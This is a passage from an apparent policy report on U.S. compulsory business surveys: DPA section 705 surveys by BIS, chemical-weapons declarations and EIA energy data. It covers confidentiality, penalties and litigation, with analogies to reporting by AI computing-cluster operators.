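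The Census Bureau asks every firm in an industry the same questions, but firms keep their books differently, so many have to regroup their figures or estimate. The Commerce Department wanted companies to have junior staff do this quickly, from preliminary numbers, without sending the form to the legal department. A lawyer who thinks an antitrust investigator may read the form will want final figures and will cut anything the company is not obliged to give. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce claimed that the Bureau could legally demand only what was in company records, and that companies provided estimates as a courtesy. Section 224 of Title 13 requires a complete and correct answer, but only to the best of the respondent's knowledge, and it would be difficult to prosecute someone for declining to make a good estimate.

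A cluster operator would be in much the same position if the government asked what share of its chips had trained new models last year and what share had served customers. It could count its chips exactly, but the split might be an engineer's estimate, and a $500 fine would give the operator little reason to make that estimate carefully.

Refusals do more damage when a few firms dominate an industry. Scammon warned that a few refusals could ruin a survey if they came from the largest firms, which were also the most likely to face an antitrust case. Ankeny had argued in 1958 that one big oil company's refusal could make his statistics worthless. The Bureau can estimate a missing corner shop's figures from thousands of similar shops, but it could not do the same for a missing operator of one of the country's largest computing clusters.

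## Commerce Department surveys for defense and arms control since 1950

The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, also runs two compulsory data collections for national security. It surveys companies to assess whether American industry could keep the armed forces supplied, and it collects reports from chemical plants under an arms control treaty. The laws authorizing these collections do not limit the government to statistical use of the answers, and their maximum penalties are much heavier than the $500 fine for ignoring a census form.

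### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III provides money for new production capacity. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the President demand information.

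The President may require reports, make people keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person," as far as he considers it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. Read strictly, this power might not cover surveys, since a study of how many firms can make ball bearings doesn't obviously help enforce or administer the act. Commerce has still run such studies since the mid-1980s. The final rule in the Federal Register (2015) quotes a 2003 amendment in which Congress confirmed that the government may use the power to study whether American industry can meet defense needs.

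The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that licenses exports of sensitive technology, conducts these industrial-base surveys. It sends its findings to the military and other agencies that want to know whether a supplier is about to fail or whether the country depends on a single foreign factory. BIS also recommends policies to make the surveyed industries more competitive.

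If a company doesn't answer, BIS can subpoena the information. If the company still refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and defying that order is contempt of court. Separately, anyone who willfully fails to answer can face up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. As with the census penalties, the general law on criminal fines may raise the $10,000 ceiling.

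The court order is probably a bigger threat to a large company than the fine. A company can pay a fixed fine and keep its figures private, but a judge can keep increasing the sanctions for contempt until the company complies.

### The secrecy rule and its exception

Section 705(d) protects an answer if the government considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. BIS considers every survey answer confidential, so a company doesn't need to ask. An official who willfully discloses an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to give one.

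Section 705(d) lets the President release a company's confidential answer if he determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense." An executive order delegated that decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. The regulations don't require BIS to warn the company first. The Under Secretary can use this exception in peacetime without new legislation, whereas in 1942 the government needed a new act of Congress to open census returns for war purposes.

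The larger difference from the census law is that section 705(d) restricts only publication and disclosure, while section 9 of the Census Act also restricts use. If a company reported that it had two idle production lines, for example, the government could in principle use that answer to decide to place a priority order with the company under Title I. That would be regulatory use, but nobody would have published or disclosed the answer.

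The Bureau of Industry and Security does make some promises about how it will use companies' answers. Its *15 CFR Part 702*, a copy of the regulations posted for companies in its survey of drug ingredients, is preceded by a statement that individual answers will not affect anyone's eligibility for government funding and that companies' forecasts are for "aggregate, statistical purposes." Those assurances are useful, but they aren't in section 705. After *St. Regis*, a statement on a website seems unlikely to bind the government, since the one on the census form did not.

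The 1962 amendment protects the copies that companies keep of their census reports, but section 705 has no equivalent for BIS surveys, so the Federal Trade Commission could presumably demand a company's copy of its survey response.

The regulations also don't specify whether showing an answer to the agency that requested the survey counts as disclosure under section 705(d). That agency may be the respondent's biggest customer. For example, a shipbuilding supplier that reports low profits and a single buyer has good reason to wonder whether the Navy's contracting officers will see its answers.

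### One survey from start to finish

BIS put its procedures into regulations (15 CFR part 702) only in 2015. If the Navy worries that too few American foundries can cast large ship propellers, it can ask BIS to investigate.

BIS must first define the study's scope and purpose, check that they fit its powers, and check that it can't get adequate data elsewhere. The Census Bureau may well hold output figures for the same foundries, but it can't share them for this purpose, so they don't count as available. BIS may therefore ask the foundries for numbers they have already given to another part of the same department.

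BIS and the Navy then choose the respondents. They look for anyone likely to have relevant information, including suppliers several steps away from the finished propeller, such as a firm that sells the metal. Universities and charities are not exempt, and the regulations define "person" broadly enough to include labor unions and federal agencies.

Most questionnaires ask about facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances, research and equipment, and BIS adds sections for the particular industry. After OMB reviews the survey, BIS sends each respondent a letter explaining the study's aims and the confidentiality rule. The cover page cites the legal duty to answer and carries the OMB control number and a burden estimate. In two recent surveys of the chip industry, companies had 30 days to reply, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

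The foundry has to answer the exact question BIS asks. If BIS asks which customers order a particular product, a list of all the foundry's customers isn't enough. If BIS asks for individual figures, the regulations treat a total as noncompliant. A nondisclosure agreement with a customer doesn't excuse the foundry from answering, because the duty under the act overrides private contracts.

A foundry can ask for an exemption if, for instance, it has been in business for less than a year, closed more than a year ago, or has no connection with the products in the study. BIS can also excuse a respondent if answering would be impractical or take too much time. Extensions usually last two weeks at most. A request for either doesn't suspend the deadline, so a foundry that waits for a reply may miss it.

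A company official certifies that the response is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. BIS then reviews it and often sends it back for changes with a later deadline. The survey isn't complete until BIS says it is. BIS encourages companies to submit unfinished forms as the deadline approaches, so that there is a record of a response and BIS can comment on it.

BIS finds that companies often put a manager or a lawyer in charge of answering its surveys, which census officials had hoped to avoid with theirs. This may make the answers more careful and also less frank.

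Finally, BIS combines the answers into a report with findings and recommendations that presents the data only in aggregate, unless officials invoke the national-defense exception. The Navy learns how many foundries can do the work and what might put them out of business. It doesn't get annual updates, because BIS has mostly used Section 705 for one-time surveys. The section would also allow regular reports, since its text refers to requiring reports and records without limiting how often.

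The proposed regulations drew only two public comments, and neither commenter mentioned having filled in a survey. BIS answered both comments at length in the Federal Register. One commenter thought the 1950 act might be outdated and that the government could spend its oversight money better elsewhere. BIS replied that this was a question for Congress. The other comment, which was rather hard to follow, discussed insurance law and the citizenship of corporations. BIS replied that the rule had nothing to do with either.

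Industry's silence is weak evidence that it was content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) explained that the rule would demand nothing the statute didn't already require and would mostly publish policies BIS had been following internally. Companies therefore had little to gain by objecting.

### Clearance for 28,000 respondents

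BIS has a generic clearance from OMB, which is a single approval for a family of similar surveys. The public comments on the general plan and its total burden. When BIS later chooses an industry to study, it submits the specific questionnaire to OMB for a quicker review, without repeating the 60-day and 30-day public comment periods.

In a June 2025 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for the approval to continue. It estimated 28,000 respondents, 8 to 14 hours per response, and a total of 308,000 hours a year. In a second notice that August, under the same title, the bureau gave the average as 11 hours and explained that generic clearance lets it finish assessments sooner.

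The estimate of 28,000 respondents a year is probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast. BIS says it has conducted more than 150 surveys since 1986, or about four a year, so each survey would need roughly 7,000 respondents to reach that total. The estimate of 11 hours per response, however, may be too low. BIS told companies that its recent chip survey would take 12 to 16 hours on average, even though it described that survey as narrower than many others it had conducted under the act.

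OMB mostly grants generic clearance for voluntary, undemanding questions, such as whether visitors liked a park, but BIS uses it for compulsory questions about a company's customers and finances. Generic clearance is convenient for surveying an industry that changes quickly, because ordinary clearance is slow and BIS can't know three years ahead which industry the military will worry about. The disadvantage is that during the comment period companies see only the general plan, not the questions they will have to answer. For example, a foundry could not have told from the June 2025 notice whether it concerned foundries.

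### Chips and drug ingredients

Congress ordered the microelectronics assessment in section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and told Commerce to use section 705 to make answers compulsory. BIS sent the survey to organizations that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States. It also invited companies that hadn't received the survey, but thought they should have, to get in touch.

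Commerce chose to conduct the survey of mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, appliances and weapons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials feared Chinese factories would flood the market and leave American ones unable to compete, even with subsidies. Respondents included firms that make products containing chips for critical infrastructure and firms that design or supply older chips made in China. BIS asked them where their chips came from, directly and indirectly.

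Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, gave reporters the main results in December 2024. About two thirds of American products that used chips contained older Chinese chips, and about half of the companies didn't know where their chips came from. The Biden administration opened a trade investigation into Chinese chips that month.

That second result also shows that a legal duty to answer can't produce facts a company has never collected. BIS had told companies to report what they knew and not to ask their suppliers, and the form let them mark information as unavailable. Many of the respondents presumably complied fully and still couldn't tell BIS what it most wanted to know.

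The third survey covered active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances in a medicine that treat the patient. Much as with chips, BIS needed the power to compel answers because a hospital or drug company may not know who makes the ingredients several steps up the supply chain.

BIS's answers to frequently asked questions and its 2025 notices don't give response rates for these surveys or describe any prosecutions. The 2015 proposal explains the penalties but doesn't cite a case in which a company paid one. BIS relies heavily on reminders, returned drafts and extra time, so it may rarely need its subpoenas. But without response rates, outsiders can't tell whether the threat of a subpoena gets better answers than the census promise of secrecy does.

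### A power with a termination date

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which the Congressional Research Service says Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Section 705 is not among the four sections exempt from expiry. A renewal passed in 2018 extended the act from September 30, 2019 to September 30, 2025, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service history.

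The Defense Production Act then lapsed until November 2025, when Congress revived it only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 moved the termination date to September 30, 2026. The only other lapse in the past forty years was longer, lasting from October 1990 to August 1991 and spanning the whole Gulf War.

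There was no second lapse in 2026. A stopgap bill moved the termination date to December 11, 2026, according to its August 2 text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2, four weeks before the old date, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The bill began as a measure on trade with Africa, as the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows, but the Senate replaced its entire text.

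It is less clear how the 2025 lapse affected companies that were partway through a survey. Public discussion focused on other parts of the act. Inside Government Contracts raised concerns about priority orders and financing, and the Congressional Research Service's account of the lapse doesn't mention surveys. The statute can be read either way. Its termination clause ends nearly all of Title VII, including section 705, but section 705 itself grants the power to collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter."

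On one reading, the two-year clause would have let BIS keep demanding answers until the fall of 2027 even if Congress had never renewed the act. A company could have replied that the clause expired along with the section containing it. The government's position seems a little stronger, because on the company's reading the clause would have no effect, but a company that wanted to delay would have had a respectable argument.

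Other rules would have limited the effects of the lapse. Under a general federal statute, the expiry of a temporary law doesn't cancel penalties already incurred, so a company that had willfully ignored a deadline in early September 2025 would still have been liable. Agencies created under the expired titles also get up to six months to wind up their affairs, according to PolicyRisk's *§4564 Termination of Chapter* (2026), though BIS has other duties and wouldn't need to close. The lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, when few officials were probably pursuing late forms.

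A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violating Title I, set in section 103, from $10,000 to $100,000. Congress could also renew the act through the annual defense authorization bill, as it did in December 2025. The House has passed this year's version, but Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that it failed a Senate vote on whether to take it up.

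A six-week lapse does little harm to a one-time survey, since BIS can extend the deadline, but it causes more trouble for regular reports. A company that had to report its computing clusters every quarter under section 705, which the Biden administration tried to use for AI developers, would have faced one gap and three new termination dates in just over a year. Its lawyers could reasonably have advised waiting to see whether Congress renewed the power before spending money on the next report.

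### Chemical plants and international inspectors

The department's arms control data collection has no end date, and inspectors can visit a plant to check what its owner has reported. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many chemicals used to make them also have ordinary uses, so member countries must report on their civilian industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

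The United States was late with its industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries had to file their first declarations within 30 days of joining, but no federal agency could require private chemical plants to report until Congress passed a law allowing it in October 1998. Commerce issued its Chemical Weapons ConventionRegulations in December 1999, and companies first reported in 2000.

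The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with other chemicals that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains mostly chemicals that can be used to make weapons and that industry doesn't produce in large amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them might be able to switch to making weapons. The amount that triggers a declaration is smaller for more dangerous chemicals.

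| Chemicals | A company must declare more than | Routine inspections apply above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: amiton and PFIB, two highly toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 metric ton |
| Schedule 2: other chemicals | 1 metric ton | 10 metric tons |
| Schedule 3 | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons |
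| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons in total, or 30 of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 metric tons in total |

All the amounts are per calendar year. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to what a plant produces, processes or consumes, so a firm that only buys such a chemical may still have to report. The other thresholds apply only to production.

Suppose that in 2025 a plant in Louisiana made 250 metric tons of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical that goes into pesticides, and used 4 tons of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, to make ink. It also made 150 tons of ordinary solvents and 40 tons of one fluorine compound, all unscheduled.

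The plant has to declare the phosphorus trichloride because it made more than 30 tons, and inspectors may visit because it made more than 200. It also has to declare the thiodiglycol, but 4 tons is too little for a Schedule 2 inspection. The solvents and the fluorine compound come to 190 tons, which is under the general threshold of 200. The plant still has to declare them, because 40 tons of a single fluorine compound is over the separate threshold of 30, but they don't make the plant subject to inspection.

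A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. If the Louisiana plant stops using thiodiglycol at the end of 2025, it must therefore keep filing through February 2028.

Reports on the past year are due at the end of February. Plants that deal in scheduled chemicals also report each September on what they expect to do the following year, and all of them must keep their records for five years. BIS checks the forms, and the government sends the national declaration to The Hague.

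The inspectors come from the international organization, and a BIS team escorts them. They give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. A Schedule 2 inspection can last four days, but an inspection of the Louisiana plant would normally last only one. The inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. If the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The company can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection, and American law forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad.

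The treaty limits the burden by capping inspections of Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants at 20 a year for each country. Most American plants in those groups can therefore expect to go years without a visit. They still have a reason to report accurately because they don't know when they will be inspected.

Confidentiality works differently here than in the census. The 1998 law exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. But the government must give the information to the international organization as the treaty requires, to congressional committees that request it in writing, and to other federal agencies for enforcing this law "or any other law." It may also publish information in the national interest, though it normally must notify the company first. Companies can sue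 the United States for harm done by inspectors, which gives them some protection against leaks abroad.

The law sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to report or keep records, and the government raises both amounts for inflation. A knowing violation can also bring a fine and up to a year in prison.

Chemical companies accepted terms that the paper companies of 1961 would have strongly opposed. Their main trade association had campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that don't join, so US membership protected their exports. The thresholds also let plant managers quickly work out whether their plants had to report, and the duty to report didn't depend on which industry officials chose to study that year.

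## Energy data after the oil crisis, from 1973

Oil companies, like the chemical companies two decades later, told Congress that they would accept compulsory reporting. In February 1974, a Gulf Oil executive testified that the government should have the power to demand operating and inventory statistics, because nothing else would fill the gaps in petroleum data (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, 2020). Five years later, Gulf and seven other companies sued to stop a compulsory energy form. By then, Congress had ordered the collection of far more than operating and inventory statistics, and the government planned to share the companies' answers with antitrust enforcers.

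### Why Congress wanted its own figures

Before 1973, federal agencies collected energy data mostly for narrow purposes, such as regulating electricity rates. A 1970 study found eight agencies collecting such data, and for oil they relied largely on what companies chose to report.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the United States sent Israel emergency aid, and Arab oil producers stopped exporting to the United States. World crude supply fell by about 7 percent. The average American price rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974, and drivers waited in long lines at gas stations. Officials considered rationing gasoline, but most of the energy data they published was a month to a year late.

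Many people also doubted that the shortage was real. Stories went around about full tankers waiting offshore, and the government could not easily refute them because its estimates came from the oil companies. S. David Freeman, who directed an energy study for the Ford Foundation, told senators that people were afraid of "being taken for suckers." An Exxon vice president wanted energy statistics to be as credible as the official figures on employment and the cost of living.

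Congress therefore needed an agency that could make companies provide data and whose data the public would believe. Subpoena power alone would not convince the public, since people who distrusted the oil companies did not necessarily trust the officials in charge of energy policy either.

### Three statutes

The Federal Energy Administration Act of May 1974 created an agency whose head could subpoena witnesses and documents and require reports from anyone engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption." This covered companies that only use energy, such as aluminum smelters, as well as those that sell it. A large data center also fits that description, and the government has since surveyed cryptocurrency miners and data centers about their electricity use.

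A month later, Congress passed the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act (ESECA). It let officials demand answers under oath and enter business premises to inspect fuel inventories and records. Its definition of energy information includes the consumption of energy "wherever carried on," without the word "major." It also covers corporate structure, costs, prices, capital investment and assets, as long as they relate to energy.

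Under these definitions, officials could ask a data center operator how much electricity its AI chips use. They could perhaps also ask how many chips it has, since that largely determines how much power the site needs. Questions about which models the operator trained or how it tested them would be harder to connect to energy policy.

ESECA protected a company's trade secrets only if the company persuaded the agency that publication would reveal them. Even then, the Attorney General, the FTC and several other agencies could get the information when they needed it for their duties, and so could congressional committees. Unlike the census law, ESECA therefore allowed regulatory use from the start.

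To make federal energy data more credible, Congress gave the Federal Energy Administration a separate statistical office in 1976, whose director had to have professional experience suited to running an energy information system. In August 1977, section 205 of the Department of Energy Organization Act replaced that office with the Energy Information Administration (EIA) and gave the EIA the data-collection powers of both 1974 acts.

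EIA's administrator can collect and analyze information without permission from anyone else in the Energy Department, and can publish statistical and forecasting reports without another federal official approving their substance. The Secretary of Energy therefore has no right to edit EIA's figures before publication, even if they suggest that the President's energy policy is failing.

That independence has limits. OMB must clear EIA's forms, and Congress sets the agency's budget every year. EIA must also give its information to any other office in the Energy Department that needs it. To check that EIA stayed separate from policymaking, Congress relied on an outside audit team. The head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, chose the team's chairman, and agencies including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the FTC each named a member.

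### Penalties and excuses

A company that defies a demand under ESECA can face a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 (*Enforcement*, 15 U.S.C. 797).

The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016) raised the civil penalty from $4,000 to $10,000. By May 2025, further inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $13,273, while the criminal fine was still $5,000, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sanctions*. The Department of Labor (2026) announced that it would not adjust its own penalties for inflation in 2026. If the Energy Department did the same, the maximum is still $13,273.

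The penalty can grow large mainly because each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A company that withheld one form for a year could in principle owe about $4.8 million, compared with $500 under the census law.

A company that does not want to file can ask the Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals for an exception. The office's decisions from the 1990s deal with these requests rather than with fines, but they give a good idea of how seriously the department took the duty to report.

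In the Department of Energy case *Sound Oil Company*, a Seattle heating oil dealer asked to stop filing a monthly form on fuel sales and prices after ten years of filing it. The company's president admitted that the form took him very little time, but he thought the survey wasted public money, and he resented that none of his competitors had to answer it. The department denied the request in 1995.

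EIA sent that form to only a sample of dealers, but it always included "certainty firms," which did business in at least four states or sold at least 5 percent of some product category in one state. EIA could replace a small dealer with a similar one after a year or so, but it had no substitute for Sound Oil because every comparable firm was already in the survey.

The office was not much more sympathetic to small firms. Martin Petroleum, a Florida dealer with three office staff, also lost, and so did a company that said the form took 40 hours, although EIA estimated about two. The office did excuse a bankrupt firm and one whose owner was having cancer treatment. It excused another company for two months because its computer operator had broken a wrist.

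Companies without exact figures could send reasonable estimates based on their accounts, as long as they told EIA if the estimates later proved badly wrong. This made the form easier to fill in and gave companies less reason to refuse. A survey of the largest computing clusters would consist almost entirely of certainty firms, meaning those large enough that the sample always includes them. An agency running one could therefore accept estimates, but it would need to be strict about exemptions.

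### The companies' case against Form EIA-28

The 1977 act required the yearly financial report that was collected on Form EIA-28. Congress wanted revenues, profits, cash flow and investments for each of a company's energy businesses. It also wanted the costs of exploring, producing, processing, transporting and selling, with results separated by energy source and region. The report had to let officials analyze how competitive each part of the industry was.

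EIA published rules for sharing companies' answers with other parts of the government. The Justice Department, the FTC, the Interior Department or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, could get an individual company's figures by stating in writing that it needed them for its lawful duties. The receiving agency had to promise not to pass the figures on, except in its own legal proceedings or in response to a request from Congress, from GAO or under the Freedom of Information Act. A company would get ten days' notice before EIA released its figures, and another ten days' notice before the receiving agency disclosed them to anyone else.

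Shell, Texaco, Phillips, Coastal States and Gulf sued on March 15, 1979, about two weeks before the first reports were due. Mobil, Union Oil and Continental joined them. The companies challenged the form's purpose, its clearance by OMB and the plan to share their answers.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts about the form's purpose. Antitrust officials had helped design the form since the spring of 1977, partly to get information for their own work, and EIA had adopted many of their suggestions. But Stapleton, the district judge, found signs that EIA had rejected more than half of them. For instance, it refused to make oil companies report refining and marketing profits separately, which the antitrust agencies badly wanted.

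The companies relied on the rule that courts will not enforce an agency's demand for information if it was made for an improper purpose. Stapleton replied that Congress had told the Energy Department to promote competition, so information about competition was energy information. The companies had not pointed to any question that was useless for energy planning.

He added that the companies would have had to answer even if sharing the data were illegal, because EIA needed the answers for its own work. In that case, a court should stop the sharing but let the collection continue. A company therefore can't refuse to file because it fears what another agency will do with its report.

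From 1973, the Comptroller General had cleared the forms of independent regulatory agencies, while OMB cleared those of other agencies. The companies challenged the clearance by arguing that EIA was independent enough to need the Comptroller General's approval. Stapleton disagreed because EIA did not regulate anybody or judge cases.

The companies also pointed out that OMB's director had called the reporting system burdensome. But the law required him only to minimize the burden, and he had dropped some questions and approved the form for just two years of data.

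Members of Congress had wanted the form soon. In the summer of 1978, Representative John Dingell wrote to OMB that its review of a form Congress had ordered could only be a formality, and that OMB could not stop EIA from sharing the answers with other agencies. In September he told GAO that its criticism of EIA's work on financial reporting might cause delay. Stapleton found nothing improper in such letters from Congress, which mostly asked for speed or argued about the law, and no evidence that they had changed OMB's decision.

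### Whether EIA could share the answers

The companies had a better argument against sharing the data with other agencies. The 1977 act applied the Trade Secrets Act to the form, and Stapleton assumed, without deciding, that the Trade Secrets Act restricts transfers between agencies as well as publication. On that assumption, EIA needed another law to authorize the transfers.

Stapleton found the duty to disclose in section 12(f) of the Federal Energy Administration Act. That section mainly concerns the Comptroller General, who may not publish trade secrets but must disclose them to other agencies "for official use upon request." The same sentence also gives this duty to "the Administrator," whose powers EIA had inherited.

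The companies replied that this covered only information the Administrator had received from the Comptroller General. The committee that settled the final text in 1974 had explained it that way in its report, as Stapleton admitted. But he found no such limit in the statute itself and saw no reason why Congress would let the Comptroller General share EIA's data while forbidding EIA to do so.

The ruling might have been different if the judge had given more weight to the committee's explanation. But the companies would still have faced ESECA, which plainly allowed sharing with the Justice Department and the FTC. EIA could presumably have reissued the form under that act, though it might have had to write a formal regulation first.

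The companies also alleged that Lincoln Moses, EIA's administrator, had wanted to keep some company data confidential until Energy Secretary James Schlesinger ordered him to share it. This allegation became more important later, but Stapleton found that EIA had made its own decision about this form. He also noted that the law on EIA's independence covers collecting and analyzing data, not disclosing it.

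He ruled for the government on every point in August 1979. The Third Circuit affirmed his decision in only a few paragraphs in *Shell Oil Company v. the Department of Energy* (1980), largely for the reasons he had given.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1981, with only Justice Lewis Powell dissenting. He counted 7,200 separate requests for information on the form, covering nearly every aspect of the companies' finances. Powell feared that prosecutors would get from EIA information that the rules protecting companies under investigation would normally stop them from demanding directly. He did not want EIA's power to become a "blanket discovery authority" for the antitrust agencies.

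Stapleton had already considered this kind of objection. He thought companies should raise the objection only if an agency used the data against them, and then with the court or agency hearing the case. This would let a company keep a particular figure out of evidence, but investigators would already have read the whole report. Powell's concern seems justified on this point, since investigators can use a document to decide whom to pursue without ever showing it to a judge.

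### The Justice Department's decision of 1991

In 1979 EIA had defended sharing companies' data, but about ten years later it refused to share such data with the Justice Department. Heating oil prices rose sharply in December 1989, and fuel prices rose again during the Persian Gulf crisis. The department suspected price fixing both times and asked EIA for individual oil companies' data.

EIA refused because, according to GAO's *Analysis of Oil Pricing*, its officials saw it as a statistical organization and believed nobody should use its company data for law enforcement. They usually gave other agencies totals. They feared that companies would cooperate less and send worse data if prosecutors could read it. The two investigations stalled for several months.

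On March 20, 1991, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the Federal Energy Administration Act requires EIA to provide company data to any federal agency that requests it for official use. EIA later told companies in its electricity surveys that official use may include enforcing federal law.

In the *Shell* rulings, Stapleton had decided that EIA was allowed to share Form EIA-28 data with the antitrust agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel went further and decided that EIA had to share data with them, and it applied this to everything EIA collected. The wording of section 12(f), that the information "shall be disclosed," supports this decision. However, the Office of Legal Counsel is part of the Justice Department, so the department that wanted the data also decided the dispute.

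EIA's independence did not help it, because that independence does not extend to disclosure. But the Justice Department did not get the data on individual companies that it had asked for. It received some other data and closed both investigations without the company-level data. Its officials still believed they were entitled to that data and planned to ask again if a future case called for it.

Investigators at the antitrust agencies wanted detailed wholesale gasoline prices, but since 1983 EIA had published a single figure that combined the prices paid by different kinds of dealers. The investigators bought the detailed prices from private data companies instead, and an FTC official told GAO that having to do so was not a major concern.

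Nobody learned whether EIA's fears were justified, because no company's confidential figures were handed over in this dispute. But any company that read the 1991 decision knew that prosecutors could obtain its answers despite a promise from EIA's statisticians. Anderson and Seltzer found in 2009 that EIA's website still presented the decision as the agency's policy.

### How CIPSEA changed the choice

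In 2002 CIPSEA, the law on statistical pledges, let EIA make confidentiality pledges it could keep. Congress reenacted the law in 2018. EIA may use answers collected under a CIPSEA pledge only for statistical purposes. It may not disclose them in identifiable form without the respondent's consent, even if the Justice Department requests them for official use.

In the pledge printed in its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019), EIA told respondents that their answers were "confidential by law" and that any employee or contractor who willfully disclosed identifiable information could face jail, a fine or both. This pledge is backed by statute, unlike the line on the census form in *St. Regis*.

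EIA does not have to give the pledge, and its surveys have offered companies three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Can the public see a company's answers? | Can the Justice Department use them in an investigation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Power plant operating data that EIA had not yet made confidential in 2001 |
| Protected but shareable | No | Yes, if it requests them for official use | Trade secrets on Form EIA-28 under the rules of 1979 |
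| Statistical use only | No | No, unless the company consents | Form EIA-914 on monthly oil and gas production in 2018 |

EIA makes data public by default, because the law requires it to release information unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. How much protection a figure needs can also change with the market. Publishing what it pays for coal poses little risk to a utility with a local monopoly, but it could do serious harm to a plant that bids against its neighbors. In 2001, as competition spread among electricity producers, EIA proposed to protect more of what individual power plants reported. The proposal, on which Federal Trade Commission staff commented (Federal Trade Commission, 2001), concerned data such as each plant's fuel use and fuel costs.

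EIA then required a company to show that publication would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and EIA could reconsider any item later. Since *Argus Leader* ended that test in 2019, a company that keeps its figures private should find it easier to prevent their public release. But other agencies can still rely on the 1991 decision to obtain answers that EIA collected without the pledge.

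In 2018, EIA used the CIPSEA pledge for 11 surveys, including one that was suspended. They covered gasoline and diesel prices, natural gas marketing and storage, oil and gas production, uranium, and energy use in homes and commercial buildings. Data from several surveys would interest price-fixing investigators.

Many people can have access to answers collected only for statistical use. That year 574 people completed the training that EIA requires for access to CIPSEA data, and 446 of them worked for contractors. EIA has to retrain them every year, keep a record of who has access, and encrypt the data it exchanges with contractors. An AI company worried about rivals and foreign spies might be more concerned about the contractors' staff than about the Justice Department.

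EIA must also keep its published totals from revealing individual answers. Suppose two companies run all the large computing clusters in a state, and an agency reports that the clusters can draw a total of 500 megawatts. A company with 300 megawatts can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival has 200. The agency would have to combine that state with others or leave out the figure, and in an industry with only a few large operators it might have to leave out a lot.

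The pledge also rules out regulatory use, so statisticians who learned that a company was building a cluster far larger than any other could not alert an agency that wanted to inspect it. EIA can choose CIPSEA when the government needs only totals, but when officials also want to act on individual companies' answers, EIA has to use one of the weaker promises and accept that companies may be more guarded.

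### Staff and money

Besides penalties and secrecy rules, EIA needs staff and money to process the forms. It had 359 full-time-equivalent federal employees and a budget of $126.8 million in fiscal year 2020, according to Lawson and colleagues. It planned to spend $54.3 million on staff and $51.7 million on outside support, including $29.3 million for surveys of energy supply and consumption.

EIA's budget has varied much more than its legal powers. In 2020 dollars, it rose from about $161 million in the agency's first year to about $247 million in 1980, when the oil companies were still in court. It then fell to about $121 million by 1984 and reached its lowest level, about $101 million, in 1997 and 1998.

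Neither Congress nor the courts took away EIA's power to ask questions during those cuts. But in 1983, as its budget fell, EIA changed its data collection and began combining the wholesale gasoline prices that investigators later had to buy elsewhere. The timing may be a coincidence. Still, a statistical agency that has to save money can drop a question or shrink a sample without a change in the law, and companies are unlikely to complain about a shorter form.

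## Broadband reports to the FCC since 2000

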